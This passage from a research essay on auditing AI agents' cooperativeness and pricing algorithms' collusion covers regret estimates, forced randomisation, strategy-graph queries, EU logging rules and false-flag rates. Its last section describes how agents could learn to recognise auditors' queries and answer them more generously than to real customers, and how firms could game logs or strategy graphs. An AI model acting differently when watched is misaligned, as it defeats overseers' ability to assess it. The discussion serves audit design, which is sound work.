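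The screens need no random variation because the rules of the auction determine who would have won with a different bid. An auditor of a buying agent could use the same method in a sealed auction if the platform released all the bids. The method wouldn't work in a negotiation, because the auditor doesn't know how the other side would have replied to a different offer.

Chassang and colleagues also let an analyst group auctions together only if the bidder could tell, before bidding, that each auction belonged to the group. An analyst can therefore group auctions by the size of a firm's own bid, but can't look only at the auctions the firm won, because every bid in that group turned out to be low enough to win. A log of negotiations that includes only completed deals has the same problem.

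The screens assume that there are no links between one auction and the next. A firm that is short of workers after winning a contract may have good reason to bid high on the next, which the tests could mistake for collusion. Failing the tests doesn't prove collusion, and Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, note that suspicious bids alone often aren't grounds for legal action. Passing is also weak evidence of honest bidding once firms know they are being watched. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that firms in one intervention began to pass a test for bid-rigging but apparently kept colluding and hid the evidence.

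*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits that examine one agent at a time can miss coordination between agents. With every bidder's record, an auditor can look for coordination directly. Chassang and Kawai describe a test on Japanese auctions in which firms bid again if every first-round bid exceeded a secret limit. The lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first-round bids were almost equal, but the second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time. The firms had probably chosen the winner in advance.

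Another test compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. If the bidding was competitive, the two groups should be alike. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed to let each school district's existing milk supplier keep the contract. Narrow winners there were much more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier, while elsewhere in Ohio the two groups were about equally likely to be.

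### From competition to cooperativeness

Regret is similar to own sacrifice because both compare what the agent earned with what it could have earned. On the server where High always earns the agent 1.4 and Low earns it 1.0, both are 0.36 per period.

Calibrated regret and own sacrifice differ if the agent ignores something it knows. Suppose Low always pays the agent 1.0, while High pays 1.6 when the resource is plentiful and 0.8 when it is scarce. The resource is plentiful half the time, and the agent always takes Low. Always taking High instead would raise its average payoff to 1.2, so its calibrated regret is 0.2. But a selfish agent that could see the state would take High only in plentiful periods and average 1.3, so the own sacrifice is 0.3. Calibrated regret is lower because it accounts only for information that the agent's actions reveal, and always taking Low reveals none.

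Regret can also be far higher than the agent's own sacrifice, as it was for the agent with the tit-for-tat partner, because it leaves out how co-players would react later. It is a reasonable estimate of sacrifice in one-off dealings, or where others couldn't notice or respond to what the agent did.

Even a perfect estimate of regret doesn't show who gained from the agent's choices. In the simulated market, suppose the second seller keeps charging 0.65. The first seller's best allowed price is 0.50. Charging 0.60 instead costs it 0.006 per round, and so would charging about 0.44. The table compares the effects of both prices with the effects of charging 0.50:

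| First seller's price | First seller's regret | Change for the rival | Change for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | +0.016 | −0.039 |
| 0.44 | 0.006 | −0.010 | +0.029 |

Both prices give the seller the same regret, but one helps the rival at the buyers' expense and the other helps the buyers at the rival's expense. The seller's log records only its own sales and profits, so detecting this difference requires a model of the buyers and the rival.

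Estimating regret also doesn't distinguish sacrifice from error. Hartline points out that a seller that deliberately sets a high price to get its rivals to raise theirs looks the same as one that doesn't know its price is too high. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that some sellers that are merely bad at pricing will fail their audit. They argue that a business has no good reason to use a poor pricing algorithm when better ones are readily available. That may be a fair rule for sellers, but an auditor who is estimating how cooperative an agent is can't treat every mistake as generosity.

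A cooperativeness auditor also looks for the opposite result from a competition regulator. The regulator wants regret to be low, so it uses the highest figure consistent with the log and adds a margin. The auditor needs regret to be high to credit an agent with a sacrifice, so it has to use the lowest figure and subtract a margin. The seller that always charged 0.50 and never tried 0.60 had a regret between 0 and 0.04. If $2r$ were 0.03, the regulator would fail the seller because it might have given up 0.04, but the auditor couldn't credit it with giving up anything.

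A reversed test would also be easy to cheat. A seller can't lower its regret by making mistakes, but an agent that wanted a high score for sacrifice could waste its user's money. The auditor would have to require evidence that other people benefited.

The result also applies only to the behaviour in the log. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller that secretly flips a coin before the first round to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one. They prove that nobody can estimate the average regret of the two programs from a single log, however long, because the log shows only the program that ran. The seller would pass their test if it ran the competitive program. That may be acceptable when the aim is to protect buyers from high prices, but an auditor deciding whether to trust an agent in its next job would want to know that it could have run the collusive one.

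## What auditors can require and what they can conclude

Most of the methods so far need data that deployed agents' logs usually lack, such as action probabilities, complete inputs and other people's payoffs. If a firm never recorded these data, an auditor can rarely recover them later, so what auditors can conclude depends heavily on what firms have to record.

### What the law makes firms keep

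The EU's AI Act has detailed logging rules only for *high-risk* systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and those that are part of products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that buys shoes or negotiates the price of a bike would not normally be high-risk.

The rules don't apply yet. An amending EU regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

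The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the main duty, which is that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Inputs that led to no match aren't on the list, so an auditor might not be able to tell how often the system missed someone.

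Companies that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* shows the same minimum for the companies that provide the system. Authorities can see a provider's logs if they give reasons, under a provision reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 74* also lets them demand the source code, but only when it is necessary and other tests have proved insufficient. None of these articles gives researchers or affected customers their own right to see the logs.

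None of them explicitly requires action probabilities, others' payoffs or complete inputs either. The closest may be a provision in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* that requires providers, as part of their monitoring, to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems where relevant. Technical standards could add detail later. Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide.

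The July 2026 amendments also give the EU's AI Office some stronger powers. If one company makes both an agent and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI does with Dots, the office can generally order that company to provide access to the agent and retain relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors to help. But these powers exist to enforce the Act, which doesn't require an agent to be considerate towards the people it bargains with.

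None of the measures described here requires a seller to record the probability of each price it might have charged. American measures on pricing software restrict what it may do. San Francisco has banned the use of algorithms to set rents, as Hartline and colleagues note, and the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage for allegedly helping landlords share confidential information. The US and many other countries punish high prices only when sellers have agreed on them, according to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025). Britain's Competition Act prohibits anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position.

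### A log fit for the estimators

An auditor who could specify the log would ask for these fields:

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent received, including instructions, memories and tool results | Confounding, which made a benefit of 0.77 look like 0.29 on the server with a hidden state |
| The options open to the agent | A baseline that includes impossible actions |
| The action requested and the action carried out | Linking an outcome to the wrong action |
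| The propensity of the whole action | Wrong weights, such as those from using the final token's probability of 0.99 instead of 0.1 |
| Model version and settings | Treating two policies as one, or rerunning the wrong model |
| The user's payoff, price limits, fees and penalties | Mistaking a hidden cost for concern for others |
| Each affected group's payoff, and how the firm measured it | Missing harm to buyers behind a benefit to a rival |
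| The state after each step | Needing far more episodes than necessary |
| Who the co-players were and which model they used | Treating copies of the agent as independent co-players |
| A serial number for every episode, including abandoned ones | Overlooking deleted episodes |
| A flag on choices made at random for the audit | Confusing forced choices with the agent's own |

Others' payoffs are the hardest field to fill because the firm usually doesn't know them. The firm could record substitutes, such as how long other users of a server had to wait, and ask a random sample of those people how they fared.

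Propensities can also take a lot of compute to estimate. If an agent reasons before it acts, the firm may have to rerun each decision hundreds of times. It could do this for a random sample of decisions and keep complete inputs for the same sample. That would be much more useful than keeping full records only of incidents, because the auditor also needs to know what the agent does when nothing goes wrong.

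Complete inputs contain other people's messages, and data-protection law takes precedence over the EU's retention periods. A firm that can't share inputs could share propensities instead, but Hartline and colleagues warn that these can be sensitive too, since they reveal a seller's pricing strategy. The auditor could also send its program to the firm, run it on the full log and take away only the totals. It would still need evidence that the log was complete. The firm could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's records with a third party, which would expose later changes but not records left out from the start.

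### Randomising a few choices

The easiest way to know an agent's propensity is to set it. Suppose an agent would always take Low on the shared server, and the operator's software switches it to High in a random 1% of periods. The log then shows about ten Highs per 1,000 periods. The other users lose 0.8 from each High, so they lose an average of 0.008 per period, or 0.4% of what they would otherwise get.

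If payoffs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten observations would let the auditor estimate the harm from High with a standard error of about 0.16, which is enough to distinguish a harm of 0.8 from none. Halving the error would take four times as many Highs, which would do four times as much harm.

Random switches also prevent confounding. On the server with a hidden state, the 100 Highs that the agent chose on its own gave an estimate of 1.68 for the others' payoff instead of the correct 1.2. Ten forced Highs would fall in plentiful and scarce periods by chance, so their estimate would average 1.2, with a standard error of 0.19.

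Switching single periods would almost never produce a long run of Highs. To measure the effects of sustained selfishness, the operator could instead force High in every period of 1% of the five-period episodes. If each High depleted the server for the next period, this would lower the others' payoffs by about 0.013 per period on average.

The losses are uneven, which the averages don't show. Whoever is using the server during a forced High loses the full 0.8, or 1.4 if the resource is scarce. Some actions are too harmful to force, such as deleting someone's files or cancelling a medical order. If the auditor leaves them out, the log will have no overlap for those actions and the auditor will have to settle for bounds, which seems acceptable given the harm avoided.

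The agent's user can consent to randomisation when signing up, but the people the agent deals with usually can't. They should at least get notice that it happens, and compensation where the loss is large. On the server, the agent's gain from the switches would cover only half of the others' loss, so someone else would have to fund the rest. Notice can change the result, because a seller who thinks a low offer might be a test may not react normally. A notice that doesn't identify which choices are forced would reduce this problem.

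Some firms may already randomise for their own benefit. Carissimo and colleagues simulated a million pairs of settings for two learning sellers. When each seller's settings were the most profitable response to the other's, both tried a random price in about 28% of rounds. Their market was very simple, but the result suggests that an audit requiring 1% randomisation wouldn't always be a burden.

### Asking a policy about situations it never met

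Querying an agent can show how it would behave in situations missing from the log. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes doing this systematically for pricing algorithms. The auditor gets a frozen copy of each competing seller's policy and queries it for the price it would charge in every possible market state. In the paper's main examples, a state is the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the previous period.

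The answers determine which state would come next, so the auditor can draw a *strategy graph*, a map with one arrow leading out of each state. Every path ends in a single state or a cycle of states that repeats forever.

A game with three prices has nine states. When the sellers compete, every state can lead straight to the low price, where they stay. Collusion requires punishing a seller that undercuts the other, so in a typical collusive map, every state except the high-price one leads through a period of low prices before returning to the high price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this by counting the states whose paths go through the busiest intermediate state. The count is one in the competitive example and eight in the collusive one.

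Across 1,800 pairs of simulated sellers trained with 15 possible prices, this count had a correlation of 0.67 with how far profits exceeded the competitive level, while the number of states leading directly to the final state or cycle had a correlation of −0.67. Neither measure requires sales, costs or a history of prices.

An auditor of cooperativeness may find the answers themselves more useful than these scores. The log of 100 cooperative rounds with a tit-for-tat partner didn't show how the partner would have responded to a defection. Querying the partner's policy would show this immediately. But that policy belongs to someone else, so the auditor of one firm's agent may have no right to query it.

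The scores can also miss cooperation. If sellers punish a price cut by charging low prices forever, the high-price state is cut off from most of the map, and the market looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method classes as competitive in the three-price game, 27 have this structure, although their learning sellers rarely developed it. The scores would also miss cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, because the largest connected part of their map is a pair of states in which they take turns defecting, even if in practice they always cooperate.

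The number of queries grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. Two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one period have 225 states, but three sellers with a memory of two periods have more than 11 million. An agent that negotiates in text has too many possible states to list, so the auditor would have to choose situations to test, starting with those a selfish agent would be likely to reach.

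Eschenbaum and Meylahn also point out that the authority must verify that the policy it queries is the one in use. The auditor can partly check this against the log. If the agent took High in 10% of logged periods but in only 2% of 400 reruns of periods sampled at random from the log, something is wrong with the copy or the inputs. This check doesn't work for situations that never occurred, where the auditor relies on the queries most.

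### What a report should contain

An auditor should choose the baseline, the horizon, the affected groups and the rule for reaching a verdict before seeing the results. The report should then give enough detail for readers to see which conclusions depend on data and which on assumptions. Here is how it might look for two of the earlier server logs, with the benefit to others in payoff per period:

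| | Server state missing from the log | High taken only in plentiful periods |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always High, with other users' policies fixed | Always High, with other users' policies fixed |
| Overlap | 100 of 1,000 periods match the baseline | None in the 900 scarce periods |
| Estimate assuming no confounding | 0.29 | No estimate possible |
| 95% sampling interval | 0.22 to 0.35 | None |
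| Range under weaker assumptions | 0.23 to 0.77, if the propensity of High was always between 0.02 and 0.18 | −0.36 to 1.80, if others' payoff is always between 0 and 2.4 |
| Verdict | Helped others, by an uncertain amount | Cannot tell |

The true benefit in the first column was 0.77, which is outside the sampling interval. It falls within the sensitivity bounds only because the auditor assumed wide enough limits on the propensity. The auditor should therefore report where those limits came from and how wide they would have to be to change the verdict.

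Auditors must be allowed to answer "cannot tell", or they will be under pressure to choose between two answers that the log doesn't support. They should also say why they can't tell. A longer log will help if the sampling interval is too wide, but if overlap or inputs are missing, auditors will need randomisation, queries or new fields.

### Most flags may be wrong

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 agents, of which 20 (2%) are uncooperative. The test flags 80% of the uncooperative agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

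| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative | 16 | 4 |
| Others | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, but a flag still raises the chance that an agent is uncooperative from 2% to about 25%. That is a good reason to investigate the agent, but not to punish anyone.

If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% and the test still caught 80% of uncooperative agents, 62% of flags would be correct. If the auditor instead kept the original false-alarm rate and flagged only agents that failed two tests with independent errors, 84% of flags would be correct, but the auditor would catch only about 13 of the 20 uncooperative agents. Two estimators applied to the same log don't have independent errors, because the same missing input can bias both. A second test that uses new data, such as a randomised trial, would be much better.

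An auditor who tries several baselines and reports the worst result is more likely to fail a cooperative agent. With five independent attempts, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 23% of cooperative agents would fail at least one. The true rate for a single attempt may also be higher than 5%, since that figure normally covers only sampling error.

### Who should bear the burden of missing data

One view is that gaps in the logs should count against the firm. The firm decides what to log, and recording a field at the time is far easier than reconstructing it later. If gaps counted in its favour, it would have a reason to record as little as possible. Hartline and colleagues follow this principle in their audit of pricing algorithms, where they assume the worst about prices a seller never tried. They argue that failing such an audit could be illegal in itself, because any seller can choose an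 algorithm that passes. Carissimo and colleagues would similarly require firms under investigation to show that they tuned their algorithms for their own profit, without coordinating with rivals.

The opposing view is that a firm shouldn't have to prove its innocence. With 2% of agents uncooperative, most of those that fail are cooperative, and small firms would find it hardest to pay for a defence. Some gaps in the logs also aren't the firm's fault. Privacy law may have required the firm to delete the data, or another company may hold it.

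A stronger objection here is that assuming the worst would penalize the most cooperative agents, because their logs have the least overlap. If an agent never took High and the auditor assumed that High wouldn't have harmed anyone, the agent would get no credit for avoiding it.

It seems fairest for the burden to depend on why the evidence is missing. If a firm failed to record something it controlled and knew it had to keep, the auditor could reasonably assume the least favourable value. If the agent never behaved selfishly, the auditor should conclude "cannot tell", and the firm could resolve the question by allowing queries or a small amount of randomisation.

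The proof required should also depend on the purpose of the audit. A company that advertises its agent as cooperative should have to show that the agent benefits others even under assumptions unfavourable to it. A regulator that wants to fine the company should have to show harm even under assumptions that favour the agent. An estimated benefit ranging from −0.36 to 1.80 would meet neither standard, so the agent would not be certified and the company would not be fined.

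### How firms and agents may adapt

Once firms know how an audit works, some will change their logs instead of their agents. If a verdict of "cannot tell" has no consequences, a firm's easiest defence is to produce a log that allows only that verdict. For example, it could set the temperature to zero so that the log has no overlap. Requiring randomisation or queries after an inconclusive audit would make this less attractive.

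Each kind of test also has its own loopholes. A seller can pass the regret test by appearing to have higher costs than it does. Colluding sellers could alter a strategy graph by changing what their policies do in states they never expect to reach, which would barely reduce their profits. They could also switch to permanent punishments, which the scores can't detect.

Carissimo and colleagues suggest a test that uses only prices. Prices count as consistent with independent tuning if they are noisy, similar for both sellers and close to the bottom of the range. Colluding sellers could easily add noise, but they couldn't keep their prices high and still pass. But an honest seller with a steady price would fail. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which pricing algorithms companies use, so it is hard to say how common such sellers are.

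Agents may adapt to an audit without any instruction from the firm. If developers train an agent on its audit scores, it may learn to favour the groups that the audit measures at the expense of those it leaves out. It may also learn to recognise auditors' queries and answer them more generously than a real customer's. Auditors can make both behaviours harder to learn by publishing the standard but keeping the sample secret, and by choosing at random which weeks, situations and groups to examine.

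The regulator wants some kinds of adaptation. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to each seller's algorithm, which guarantees that the combination has low regret. A seller that adapts to the rule by installing the wrapper prices more competitively as a result. A similar wrapper could cap how often the server agent takes High when other users are waiting, and the auditor would then only have to check that the cap was working.
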